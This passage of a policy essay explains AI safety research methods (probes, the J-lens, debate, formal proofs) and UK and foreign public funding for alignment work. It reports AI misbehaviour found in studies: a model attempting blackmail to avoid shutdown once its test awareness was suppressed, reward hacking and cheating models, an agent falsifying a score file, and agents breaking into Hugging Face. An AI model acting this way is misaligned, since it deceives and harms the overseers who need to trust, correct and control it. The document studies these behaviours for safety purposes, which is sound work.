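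The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides safety research by stage of engineering. Bengio and colleagues classify interpretability and mathematical guarantees as ways to verify that a system does what its developers specified, and the supervision of highly capable systems as a way to control them in use.

Some research would remove a dangerous ability instead of explaining it. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. The model was then more than ten times as resistant to learning that material through further training as models whose safeguards were added after training. Filtering gives assessors a reason to doubt that a model has the ability even before they test it, so a test that doesn't find the ability is more convincing. But nobody knows which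 abilities filtering works for, and a user might still supply the missing text in a prompt.

### Reading a model's internal state

Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal computations represent and do. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a series of layers. After each layer, the model's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers.

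A probe uses those numbers to answer one question, such as whether the model has recognised a test. To build one, researchers give the model examples that they have labelled "test" or "real use", record its state at a chosen layer, and find the weights that best separate the two groups. A common version is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of numbers, w·h is the sum of those numbers after the probe multiplies each by its weight, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the example is a test. Researchers can then apply the probe to new text with very little computation.

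A probe detects only the information its makers chose to look for. It may also pick up information that the model holds but does not use, so detecting it does not show that it affected the model's behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) describes both problems and offers a different method.

For every token in the model's vocabulary, they looked for the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. If h is the model's state at some layer and z is its state at the final layer, the derivative ∂z/∂h describes how a slight change in h alters z. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this derivative over many positions in 1,000 texts:

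J = average of ∂z/∂h

To read a new state, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last step, which gives each token a score. The reading is the list of highest-scoring tokens. They call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, because a table of derivatives like J is called a Jacobian. The averaging separates a general readiness to produce a word from how one particular text uses it.

In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. A reading of the model's internal activity contained "spider", which was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.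 The model was therefore using these patterns to work out its answers.

Gurnee and colleagues call this set of patterns the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes a small selection of information available to the whole brain. They split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. But when they replaced it with the matching part of another concept's representation, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest. When they removed the most active contents of the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but could do almost no multi-step reasoning.

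The researchers also used the method to study test awareness. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive who plans to shut the model down that day is having an affair. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings before it had written anything. The researchers then suppressed the patterns for 28 such words and word fragments. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%.

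With 180 clean runs, testers could have used the formula for rare failures to conclude with 95% confidence that the model attempts blackmail in fewer than 1.7% of runs of this scenario. That conclusion would have been wrong for a model that believed the situation was real, provided the suppression changed only that belief. The suppression may have had other effects, as it may have in Anthropic's earlier experiments, because the suppressed words included "fake", which also appeared when another Claude model recognised forged search results. Sonnet 4.5 still refused on ethical grounds in most of the runs with suppression, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test.

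Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fraud" and "secretly" ranked high in its readings at the start of its responses, but they hardly ever did in a comparison model without that training. The other model had a hidden aim of getting high scores from the biased software that grades answers during training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readings even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23.

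The researchers knew what was wrong with both models, which made it easier to choose the words to look for. Auditors who look inside a model must also choose the right situations to examine. The cheating model gave no signal on requests unrelated to coding, so an auditor who read its internal state only during ordinary conversations would have missed the problem.

A worrying word in a reading is a reason to investigate, but its absence does not show that a model is safe. The J-lens can identify only concepts that match a single token, and it does not show how they relate to one another. Some readings make no sense to the researchers. The researchers do not claim that all harmful reasoning passes through the J-space, and they suggest that a model might carry out a well-practised misbehaviour without it. A developer who claimed from a clean reading that a model had no intention to deceive would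 have to assume that the lens could detect any such intention.

The research has also produced a way to change a model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection when someone interrupted a task to ask for one, then tested it without interruptions. In 27 cases where the model reported on work in which an agent had invented a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for ethical words that the training had added, the score rose to 0.22. This is better evidence than an improved score alone, because it identifies what produced the improvement. But once a developer has trained such words into a model's J-space, their presence there is weaker evidence that the model means well.

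Developers could ruin the tool by rewarding models for clean readings, just as they could by grading a model's chain of thought. Bengio and colleagues describe this risk for monitors in general. They also think it is unclear how much practical value interpretability adds to simpler methods. Suppressing test awareness is a promising example of what foundational research could supply, because testers who see only a model's replies cannot do it. The bound Srivastava calculated for testers with access to a model's internals is a less persuasive example, since most of its advantage came from samples of real use.

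### How could people supervise a system more capable than they are?

Interpretability can reveal that a model is hiding something, but people may also be unable to judge the work it does openly. Suppose a model writes 100,000 lines of software and its developer rewards it when reviewers approve. If the reviewers miss subtle faults, training rewards software that looks right, whether or not it is. Research on "scalable oversight" looks for ways that weaker supervisors can oversee stronger systems.

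One method is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. One model claims that the software is safe, and a second model of similar ability tries to show that it isn't. The second model might point to line 61,204 and describe an input that makes the code there fail. The first then has to explain why the input is harmless, and they continue until they disagree about a point small enough for the judge to check. If a claim is false, the argument for it must contain an error, and a skilled opponent should be able to lead the judge to it. Training rewards the model that wins, so the models should learn to argue honestly.

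Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, gives a reason to think this could work. A judge with limited time can solve only fairly easy problems alone. With one adviser, the judge can also settle problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. With two opposing debaters who argue perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though it might need an enormous amount of time.

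A board game shows why an opponent helps so much. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves and a judge wants to know whether the first player can always win. If the second player has ten options at each of 20 turns, a full winning strategy must cover 10²⁰ sequences of play, far too many to check. But the judge can instead have two perfect players play the game once, with one arguing that the first player can always win and the other denying it. The player whose claim is true will win, so the judge needs to follow only 40 moves.

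The theorem shows what a judge could learn under ideal conditions. Real models do not argue perfectly, and few safety questions have rules as clear as a board game's, so researchers need experiments to find out whether ordinary debates help. In 2023 Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges could not read in full. The judges reached the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. This supports the basic idea, but the debaters were human, and their main advantage over the judges was having read the story.

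In 2025 Buhl and colleagues at AISI sketched a safety case for a model trained by debate. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument has four claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest while the company is using it, because debate training continues.
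4. The company uses the agent only for work in which a few errors are tolerable.

If all four claims held, the company could claim that the agent would not cause severe harm by sabotage, even if it was able to. Test scores alone could not support that conclusion, which would hold even for research that the company's staff could not check. But the fourth claim excludes decisions in which one mistake could be disastrous, such as approving an update for millions of computers. The sketch also depends on training that makes the agent try enough different strategies, because an agent that held back its best arguments during training might never learn the honest way to win.

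A known obstacle to debate is the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater offers a proof with 1,000 steps, knowing that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. If the honest debater cannot find the faulty step either and has to guess, it has one chance in 1,000 of pointing the judge to it. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a form of debate in which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. Their proof requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the debaters' estimates do not overturn the conclusion. Nobody knows how many important questions meet that condition.

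Judges make mistakes too, and a system trained on their judgments will learn to exploit any mistake they make consistently. Bengio and colleagues therefore want methods that still work when people make systematic errors, and they caution that debate might not scale to superhuman systems. Developers already use AI systems as overseers, but nobody has verified that these systems are aligned, which Bengio and colleagues call a core gap. A chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger system, would also accumulate errors. If each of five stages worked 95% of the time and failures were independent, the chain would work about 77% of the time.

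Better supervision could even increase the danger, because it would help companies train more capable systems, perhaps beyond what people could monitor. Bengio and colleagues point out that the ability to oversee highly intelligent systems is useful for more than safety, and warn against presenting research as safety work if it does not improve safety overall.

### What would a mathematical guarantee cover?

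Some researchers want to prove that a system is safe instead of inferring it from examples. Their method has three parts. A world model predicts the consequences of an action, a specification states which consequences are acceptable, and a verifier checks that every action the system is allowed to take meets the specification, according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls a large battery whose charge must stay between 10 and 90 units. The world model predicts that each instruction changes the charge by the amount requested, give or take 1 unit. If the charge is at 86, the verifier lets the AI add 3 units, because the charge would then be at most 90. It blocks a request to add 4 and instead moves the charge towards the middle. If the charge starts within these limits, it stays within them after each instruction, and therefore after any number of instructions.

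The proof covers every request the AI could make, including untested ones. It holds whether or not the AI is aligned, recognises tests or has hidden abilities, provided that the AI can affect the battery only through the verifier. But if the real error is sometimes 2 units, the charge can reach 91. The proof also doesn't rule out the battery overheating while its charge stays within the limits, because the specification does not mention temperature. Both are examples of the gap between a formal description and reality that worried Littlewood and Strigini.

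The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious and uncertain research, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to pursue this approach. t3n's *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“* described the original plan in 2024. The programme would combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs and build a "gatekeeper" AI to check AI agents in areas such as transport and energy. The gatekeeper was still hypothetical, and existing proof methods worked only on fairly small systems.

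By April 2025 nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project, SAGEflex, concerned the use of AI to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. Grid operators had not adopted this approach because it lacked safety guarantees. The team's tasks included writing rigorous safety specifications, so researchers did not have specifications ready to use even for an engineered system like a power grid.

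Critics object that nobody can write an adequate specification for most of what people want from AI. A developer can state limits for a battery, but cannot define "do not harm the user" precisely enough for a proof. The 2026 Singapore Consensus supports much of this objection. Bengio and colleagues describe fundamental limits to specification and give the example of chatbots that learned to pander to users because their training rewarded approval. A rule about single actions would also miss harmful projects made up of individually harmless steps. People disagree about how AI should behave, and the Consensus calls that problem "fundamentally unsolvable", although voting and similar procedures can produce an acceptable compromise.

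Even supporters of the research acknowledge the difficulty. UK AISI quotes Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who advises the Alignment Project, as saying that the goals of alignment may be simple to state but need much more research to make concrete. Another adviser, Andrea Lincoln, favours provable guarantees because a solution must be "robust to optimization pressure". A system that searches hard for a high reward will tend to find any gap between the rule it is given and the purpose of that rule. This tendency is a good reason to prefer a proof to a sample of tests, but it also makes an error in the specification more dangerous.

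One possible reply is to do without a single perfect specification. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposed AI system that takes no actions itself but estimates the probability that another system's proposed action would violate any plausible interpretation of the safety rules. It would block the action if that probability were too high. This approach would tolerate some vagueness in the rules, but someone would still have to decide which interpretations were plausible, and a cautious system might block a lot of useful work.

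Safeguarded AI has since changed course. In 2025 ARIA was looking for one team to lead the programme's machine-learning work, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). That November, ARIA (2025) reported that it had abandoned the selection and wanted to expand another part of the programme into a mathematical toolkit for checking software, hardware and other systems. ARIA revised its plan in May 2026. Its *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme now focuses on these tools and their use in cybersecurity because AI is advancing rapidly. ARIA was still inviting proposals that autumn, though it expected to fund only a few projects.

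ARIA did not attribute the change to the problem of specification, but that problem is often smaller in software. A programmer can state exactly what it means for a program never to write past the end of its memory. GPT-4 Turbo exploited flaws of this kind far more often with better scaffolding, and testers could not have known in advance how much the scaffolding would help. If a program is proved to have no such flaw, no model can exploit one, so defenders do not need to know how much scaffolding helps. The proof would not protect against a stolen password or a hardware fault.

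AI may also make proofs easier to produce. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* notes that AI agents now write software much faster than people can verify it, and proposes using AI for the mathematical work as well. The AI that writes a proof does not have to be trustworthy, because a small, conventional program can check each step. People would still have to read the specification and decide whether it matched what they intended. Bengio and colleagues also suggest proving properties of the measures used to contain AI systems, which might prevent some escapes like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But a proof about a sandbox would not show what the model inside would do elsewhere.

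For leading language models as a whole, guarantees are still a long way off. The Singapore Consensus concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how such systems behave. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, then a programme director at ARIA, said that the science needed before anyone could assume advanced systems are reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He saw controlling and mitigating the harms as the next best option, according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, which reports on his interview with the Guardian.

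### Has any of this research changed a decision to release a model?

Interpretability is the only one of the three approaches that developers already use to assess leading models. Bengio and colleagues report that some companies use it to supplement their alignment evaluations and to monitor models in use. It has therefore contributed evidence to release decisions, but it is unclear from the companies' accounts whether it has ever changed one. Gurnee and colleagues took several examples from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model had edited a score file instead of improving the system it was meant to work on. The J-lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false values, which helped explain an act already visible in the transcript.

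Debate cannot yet support a decision to release a leading model, because AISI's safety case based on it is a sketch with unsolved research problems at several steps. Proofs can support decisions about particular programs, but not about the general behaviour of a language model. Companies that added biological safeguards in 2025, and Anthropic when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, cited what the models could do or what tests could not rule out.

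## Why do governments pay for this research, and what have they funded?

Companies have seldom, if ever, decided whether to release a model based on foundational safety research, and those that sell AI already pay for some of this research. Supporters of more public funding have to show either that too little research would be done without it or that governments must do some of the work themselves. Governments and researchers have made both arguments, but their reasons do not all justify the same kind of spending.

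### Would companies pay for enough of it?

Economists call something a public good if many people can use it at once and its producer can't easily keep anyone out. Published research is close to a public good. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models would cost £10 million to develop and would be worth £4 million to each of five developers and £20 million to the public. It would be worth £40 million in total, yet no developer would pay for it alone. The five could split the cost at £2 million each, but each would do better if the other four paid, so they may never reach a deal.

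In general, a company that would gain b from research costing c will pay for it alone only if b > c. Society gains if

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > c

where the sum includes everyone who benefits. Research that helps many people a little can easily pass the second test while failing the first for every company.

The argument for public funding is weaker where one company would gain enough from the research to pay for it alone. Customers will not buy a model that deletes their files, so developers have their own reasons to study misbehaviour. Anthropic paid for and published the research behind the J-lens. Public money might replace money that a company would have spent anyway. Private funding is likely to fall furthest short for work that mostly benefits others, such as ways for outsiders to check a company's claims, or evidence that a popular training method is unsafe.

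Governments, like companies, have a reason to wait for others to fund this research, because a result that British taxpayers pay for helps every other country too. When the UK launched its main fund for this research in July 2025, it recruited foreign partners and described the task as a shared international responsibility. In the UK government's launch announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers also argued that a lack of trust is holding back the adoption of AI and that solving alignment would remove this obstacle. That is a weaker reason for public spending, because the companies selling AI have the most to gain from customers' trust.

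Competition may also push companies towards research that produces results soon. Geoffrey Irving, who helped to devise debate as a training method, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he writes that he used to think most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside companies, but now considers that a mistake. He argues that company researchers concentrate on work that needs full access to the most advanced models and then come to see it as the most important work, and that groupthink narrows the range further. Irving had a stake in this conclusion, because he was leaving to start an independent research organisation when he wrote it.

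OpenAI partly agrees, although its interests are different. It accepts in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that AI developers have no special advantage in many kinds of useful research. It wants independent teams to explore theoretical ideas that might not fit any company's plans but would still matter if today's methods stopped working.

If five approaches to alignment each have a 10% chance of success and their outcomes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. If all five rest on the same assumption and therefore succeed or fail together, the chance is only 10%. A government could therefore improve the odds by funding different ideas, even if none was individually better than what companies were already doing.

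None of this proves that competition is the cause. Companies have supported slow and uncertain work, including interpretability, and Irving attributes the narrow range to groupthink, company culture and companies' advantage in certain kinds of research, without mentioning commercial pressure. Governments are not reliably patient either, because ministers change and budgets come up for review.

### What can a government do that others cannot?

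In 2023 the UK Government gave different reasons. It said that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the largest AI companies, that nobody outside could verify the results, and that companies' safety research followed no common standard of quality. These are good reasons to have outside testers, but testers need access to models and records more than they need research grants. Research helps mainly by producing tools for checking claims, such as secure hardware.

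Some outside checking does not need a government. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in Redwood Research, a non-profit, to help investigate. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that a charitable funder, Coefficient Giving, supports Redwood. But OpenAI chose whom to invite, and no charity can give itself legal powers to inspect a company. A parliament can give those powers to a public body.

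The UK Government also argued that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. This is a good reason to employ a government team with security clearance, but it does little to justify grants for published work by university mathematicians, who can study debate or learning theory without access to classified information.

Governments also fund research because officials cannot write sensible rules for a technology they do not understand. Irving recalls that within days of his arrival, colleagues wanted his help getting the technical details right in the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. People who do research themselves are better placed than hired consultants to tell when a company's account of its methods is wrong, and such researchers may be unwilling to join an organisation that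 offers only routine testing. This argument supports research inside government more than grants to outsiders, although the government loses the expertise whenever its researchers leave.

To avoid paying for work that would happen anyway, the UK Government said that AISI would focus on research that "cannot or is not taken forward" by universities or industry. This rule is hard to apply because companies keep many of their research plans private, so AISI has to guess what they would do without public support. Researchers may also have neglected a topic because it is unpromising. Applied literally, the rule would discourage AISI from repeating a company's experiments, which is one of the few ways to check them.

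### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest effort to fund neglected work is the Alignment Project, which the UK government launched on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. It offered grants of up to £1 million each, along with up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Private investors could also put money into alignment start-ups. Irving, then at AISI, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time".

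Universities, non-profits and companies could all apply. The UK government's notice to applicants, *The Alignment Project*, encouraged applications from people in other fields who had never considered the subject. Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September, to submit a first proposal. Those shortlisted were then to spend four weeks developing it with a researcher from AISI.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and, after expert review, announced in February 2026 that it would fund 60. By then, new partners had added £12 million to the fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the fund totals over £27 million and supports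 projects in eight countries.

If AISI divided £27 million equally, each project would receive about £450,000. At that average, the 41 shortlisted proposals it turned down would have cost about £18 million more. The many applications show that researchers want the money, but they are weaker evidence that good safety research lacks funding. Researchers apply for most grants they are eligible for, and AISI may have judged many of the proposals poor.

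The February announcements described the £27 million as available for research. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* has since described it as awarded in the first round. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that AISI pays grants monthly in arrears, as researchers report on agreed milestones, so the amount paid will trail the amount awarded until the projects end.

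The funders include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, two British public research funders (UK Research and Innovation, and ARIA) and charities such as Schmidt Sciences. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services joined at the launch, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, a fifth of the £27 million total and nearly half of what the fund gained after its launch. In February the government published no such figure for the other funders, so readers could not tell how much of the total came from taxpayers.

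AISI chose three projects to illustrate the range of funded work. One belongs to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop what it calls Scientist AI. The system is meant to track where information from the web came from and how far to trust it, so that it can separate fact from opinion. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language, which should make the reasoning easier for people to follow. LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own aims.

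The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead another project, which uses the theory of incentives and information. They study how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and whether designers could influence that behaviour by choosing what the system remembers. A developer can make an AI agent forget a conversation, which an employer cannot do with a human employee. This may allow forms of control that economists have not needed to consider.

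The physicist Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, both at Stanford, work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Many different settings of the weights can score equally well on the training data, and developers can't predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed an optimiser whose results should follow a known probability distribution. Their project will test it at a larger scale and see whether it can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones.

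The work on memory and on optimisers fits AISI's rule fairly well, because neither project is likely to improve a product soon and each brings in people from outside AI safety. Bengio, whose organisation LawZero also received a grant, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which guides its direction and research focus. AISI said that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and nothing suggests that Bengio took part in the decision about LawZero. But AISI could easily have explained in its announcement how it had handled the connection, and it did not.

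### What happened to the second round?

In February the UK government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August AISI had said on its website, without giving a reason, that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

Two explanations fit what AISI and its former staff have published, although nobody has confirmed either. One is that the fund had run out of money. If AISI awarded the whole £27 million in the first round, it needed new pledges before it could hold another.

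The other is that AISI lost the people who ran it. Irving left in 2026 to return to California for family reasons. He and members of AISI's alignment team, which they describe as the team that ran the Alignment Project, founded a non-profit research organisation called Resolution with researchers from a group called Timaeus. The programme had taken a lot of the team's time. Four weeks of help for each of 101 shortlisted applicants comes to about 400 weeks of support, even if each sponsor gave only part of the week to it. Irving planned to keep advising AISI, and the founders do not connect their departure with the cancelled round.

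AISI has announced no direct replacement, though it said in August that it expected to run further academic grant programmes. A charity now funds some of the work instead. Resolution, a new organisation, reports in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it is guaranteed $108 million and will receive another $52 million if it meets conditions on hiring and computing needs. At the October 2026 exchange rate, the full grant is worth about £120 million, more than four times the funding for the whole Alignment Project.

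Resolution will use a small part of the grant to fund other groups' research, but that does not replace a competition open to mathematicians, economists and physicists around the world. Resolution plans to hire experienced people and does not currently intend to train those who need much mentoring. It also says a shortage of experienced researchers is one obstacle to spending the money now available. If so, losing a programme that brought newcomers into the field may matter more than losing £27 million.

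### Other grants and the 2026 Budget

AISI's first grants, the Systemic Safety Grants, were for societal resilience rather than alignment. They support research on how AI might disrupt systems that many people depend on, such as hospitals, energy grids and financial markets. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that the government set aside £8.5 million for the scheme and released £4 million for its first phase, with up to £200,000 for each project. AISI selected 20 projects, which respond to the claim that effective governance takes more than risk assessment.

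The Challenge Fund, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on subjects including safeguards and misuse. In *Grants*, AISI asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition applies AISI's founding rule to applicants, who have an incentive to say they meet it.

Since then the government has put much more new money into security, giving AISI an extra £120 million in its October 2026 Budget. It had put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI in 2023. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the extra funding to the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during tests.

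techUK's *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the British technology industry's trade body, counts at least £415 million for AI security in the package. That includes £165 million for defences against biological threats and £130 million for two cybersecurity projects. Professional Security's *Budget comments* adds £40 million for a unit that will investigate AI agents that go out of control. techUK lists no new fund for alignment research, though AISI could pay for one out of its £120 million.

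Most of this money will help Britain detect and withstand attacks, which is useful whether or not anyone learns to align AI systems. Ministers can also show voters a laboratory or a cyber defence centre within a few years. These advantages help explain why a government might favour protection over basic research, even if it accepts the case for both.

### How do other governments compare?

The table lists the British programmes alongside the main sums that other governments have announced. Many of the foreign sums pay for testing as well as research. These sums are as first announced, and later budgets may have changed them.

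| Government | Programme | Sum | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Alignment Project | Over £27 million from all funders | Awarded, paid in arrears |
| United Kingdom | ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Pledged in 2024; ARIA later changed its plans |
| United Kingdom | Systemic Safety Grants | £4 million of a planned £8.5 million | 20 projects selected |
| Canada | AI safety institute, including research grants | C$50 million over five years | Pledged in 2024 |
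| United States | National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million, partly from charities | $10.9 million awarded in 2023 |
| United States | Research programme in the 2025 AI Action Plan | None stated | Proposed |
| European Union | Technical help with AI safety for the EU's AI Office | About €9 million | Put out to tender in 2025 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, later the country's AI safety institute | S$50 million | Pledged in 2022 |
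| Australia | AI safety institute | A$29.9 million | Pledged in 2025 |

Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024, but its early work was mainly guidance on evaluation and red-teaming, not grants for foundational research. The EU's contracts also mostly concern assessing risks, because the AI Office needs evidence to enforce a law. Singapore's centre covers digital trust technologies in general, including the protection of private data.

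The American entries include both a proposal and a funded programme. The White House called for research on interpretability, control and robustness in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, a week before the Alignment Project began. It wanted DARPA, the military's research agency, to lead the work with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. The plan set no budget. The National Science Foundation's older programme chose its first researchers in 2023.

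Canada and Australia have also put money into the British fund, which suggests that pooling can partly overcome the temptation to let other countries pay. But international cooperation does not always include research. In October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security that, according to the St Kitts Nevis Observer, covers common standards, information sharing, staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The two governments gave no funding figure and did not list foundational research among the partnership's three priorities.

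Britain therefore seems to have been unusually generous, at least among the programmes in the table. Its largest commitment went to ARIA rather than AISI. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts this commitment, for Safeguarded AI, at £59 million. It also estimates that Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder in the field, paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. The £15 million (about $20 million) that the UK and its partners offered through the Alignment Project in 2025 was a large addition by comparison.

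That comparison has since changed. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has made a grant to Resolution that is about 13 times the 2024 figure. Resolution says it went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks, whereas the Alignment Project took almost seven months from launch to first awards. The claim that nobody else will pay for this research is weaker than it was in 2025. But Coefficient Giving gave the money to one organisation, while AISI spread a much smaller sum across 60 teams with different ideas.

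AI companies' budgets are much larger than these public grants. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion of operating expenses in the previous year. At that rate, it spends as much as the whole Alignment Project's budget in a little over a day. Most of that money pays for things other than safety, so the figure doesn't show that Anthropic spends more on alignment than governments do, but public grants clearly cannot match companies in research that needs very large computers. Grants can achieve more in theoretical research, where the main cost is a few people's salaries.

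The British government also funds AI research that is not mainly about safety. Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research* describes a new Fundamental AI Research Lab that will receive up to £40 million over six years, plus computing time worth tens of millions of pounds. The lab is meant to find new uses and abilities for AI, although one research official also hopes it will strengthen trust and reliability.

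### Does company money compromise the research?

OpenAI and Anthropic help to fund the Alignment Project, and AISI also tests their models. A company could steer grants away from research that might embarrass it. Researchers who hope for another grant, or for access to a company's models, may also avoid such subjects without anyone telling them to, which would be harder to notice.

OpenAI says its grant does not influence how AISI selects projects. The timing supports this, since applications had closed five months before OpenAI announced its contribution, and the company says it paid for more of the proposals that reviewers had already assessed. Renaissance Philanthropy helped administer the grant. However, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were partners from the beginning, before anyone had applied.

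AI companies could also influence the project through its advisers. Transformer points out that one adviser, Zico Kolter, is on OpenAI's board. Another, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind, and a third, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate its rogue agents. These ties do not show that any of them acted improperly. Few people have enough expertise to advise such a fund, and most of them work for or with someone who has a stake in the results. AISI could still publish how advisers withdraw from decisions that affect their employers.

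The strongest argument for accepting company money is that it pays for research that might not otherwise happen. If OpenAI had not contributed its £5.6 million and no one else had made up the difference, AISI could have funded about 12 fewer average-sized projects. The public-good argument also suggests that companies should contribute, because they will use the results and taxpayers would otherwise pay to make private products safe.

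A compulsory charge could raise money from the companies without depending on their goodwill. Britain already funds its financial regulator through compulsory fees on financial firms. Companies could not threaten to stop paying when they disliked the findings, and the government could decide the size of the fund in advance. Parliament would have to pass a law, though, and some of the largest AI developers might argue that a British charge should not apply to research done mainly abroad.

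Charitable funding can also have this problem. According to The Next Web, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The budgets of charities that rely on such gifts could rise and fall with the value of the companies whose products they study.

Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them better access to models, but decided against it because they wanted to be free to warn others if their research found only obstacles to alignment. They also feared that an employer's urgent problems would draw them away from unusual ideas. Public grants can protect the same freedom if researchers can publish unwelcome results without asking a funder first.

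Donating a company's own products creates a closer tie than a cash grant. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit, will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the companies' share consists mainly of computing and model credits, access to advanced models and technical support. Those credits probably cost the companies less to provide than their stated value. The lab can spend a company's model credits only on that company's models, whereas it could spend cash anywhere. It will have some alternatives, because the British company Basecamp Research will provide access to its biology models and Google DeepMind will look to do the same.

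Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, raised a similar concern about the Alignment Project in Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). He welcomed the money but warned against depending too much on foreign technology companies for the infrastructure that holds national data. Civo competes with some of those companies, so he would benefit if the government took his advice, but his point still applies to any research programme that runs on donated computing.

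AISI needs OpenAI's permission to test the company's models, and it probably depends on that more than on OpenAI's money. It could replace OpenAI's £5.6 million with less than a twentieth of the extra funding it received in October.

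## Is research the right complement to testing?

AISI still has to decide how to use the extra money. On 29 November 2026, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, described the state of safety science in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as writing that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". They added that there is no reliable evidence that these techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

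In 2023 the government said only that evaluations were not sufficient. AISI has now reached a similar conclusion about safety techniques in general, which much safety research tries to produce. This could be a reason to do more research, because the techniques need improving, or to rely on something else, because they may not improve in time. The main alternatives are legal powers over developers, stronger defences in society and slower development of AI.

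### Can research keep pace with AI?

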